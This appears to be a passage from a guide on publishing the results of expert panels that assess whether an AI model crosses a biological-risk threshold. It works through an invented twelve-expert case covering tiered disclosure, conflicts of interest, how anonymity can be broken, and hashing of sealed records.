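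Publishing names separately from answers makes this check possible and gives dissenters some protection, but the protection is imperfect. If all the answers are below 1 per cent, everyone knows roughly what each person said. A rare specialty can also give someone away, and the tournament's biology group had only one synthetic biologist. Simple arithmetic can also reveal an answer. Suppose a named expert withdraws from a panel of twelve, and the report gives the mean as 10.58 per cent with that person's answer and 7.91 per cent without it. The missing answer is

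$$12 \times 10.58 - 11 \times 7.91 \approx 40$$

per cent. Organisers should look for such combinations before they publish anything.

### Three levels for a panel of twelve

The following invented case has three levels of disclosure. Anyone can read the public level. A regulator or an independent reviewer can read the second. A government body with secure storage keeps the third sealed, and the regulator can open it only if there is a serious incident or evidence of falsification.

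A company wants to know whether its new model could help small teams of biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory task on the way to making a virus. An outside organiser asks twelve experts for the probability that it could. The company has committed in advance to treating the threshold as crossed if the median final answer is 10 per cent or more. Two of the experts are employees and two are its paid consultants. They all answer privately, discuss their reasons and answer again. The organiser publishes these percentages:

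| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Final answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 40 |

The organiser divides the rest of the record as follows.

| Item | Public | Regulator or reviewer | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Names, fields, payments and shareholdings; how the organiser chose the members; how many people declined | Who declined and why; which name belongs to which code | Nothing |
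| Question | Full wording, except for a general description of the laboratory task | The exact task | Nothing |
| Rounds | Dates; both sets of answers; a description of the feedback | Notes of the discussion; all messages to experts about their answers | Nothing |
| Dissent | Short reasons for the highest and lowest answers, approved by the experts who gave them | Full reasons, without usable instructions | Passages with usable instructions |
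| Aggregation | The rule, the date of the commitment, and the results under other rules | The signed protocol and the calculations | Nothing |
| Evidence | A list of the tests and documents the experts saw | The briefing, including trade secrets | Model outputs that would work as laboratory instructions |

The company doesn't get the list that links names to codes, even though it commissioned the panel, because its two employees would otherwise have little protection. A specialist with security clearance checks whether the sealed passages are dangerous, since METR's experience with the mislabelled redaction suggests that labels can be wrong.

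An outsider can learn a lot from the public level. The final median is 6 per cent, so the company followed its own rule when it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The mean is 10.6 per cent, so a rule based on the mean might have led to the opposite decision. The median would have reached 10 per cent only if at least three experts had given higher answers. All seven experts who changed their answers after the discussion lowered them, which is a good reason to ask the reviewer what happened between the rounds.

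The outsider can also look up the named experts' publications and interests, but can't tell which answers came from the four with ties to the company. The reviewer sees who gave each answer, and reports that those four had a median of 2.5 per cent and the other eight a median of 9 per cent. The decision would have been the same without the four, but only by a narrow margin.

Publishing the group medians reveals something about individual answers. From the twelve answers and a median of 2.5 per cent for a group of four, readers can work out that at least three of the four said 3 per cent or less. The reviewer should probably publish the figures anyway, because readers need to know about a conflict of interest. The organiser would have to warn the four before they answered.

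The organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that others can detect later changes. If anyone alters even one character, the code will no longer match. A matching code shows that the file is unchanged, but not that it was complete or honest in the first place.

The public still can't check whether the laboratory task was the right one to ask about. If attackers could avoid that task, all twelve experts' answers might be accurate but have little bearing on the risk. The reviewer, who can see the exact task, should publish an opinion on whether it was a sensible choice, along with their name, qualifications, funding and terms of access.
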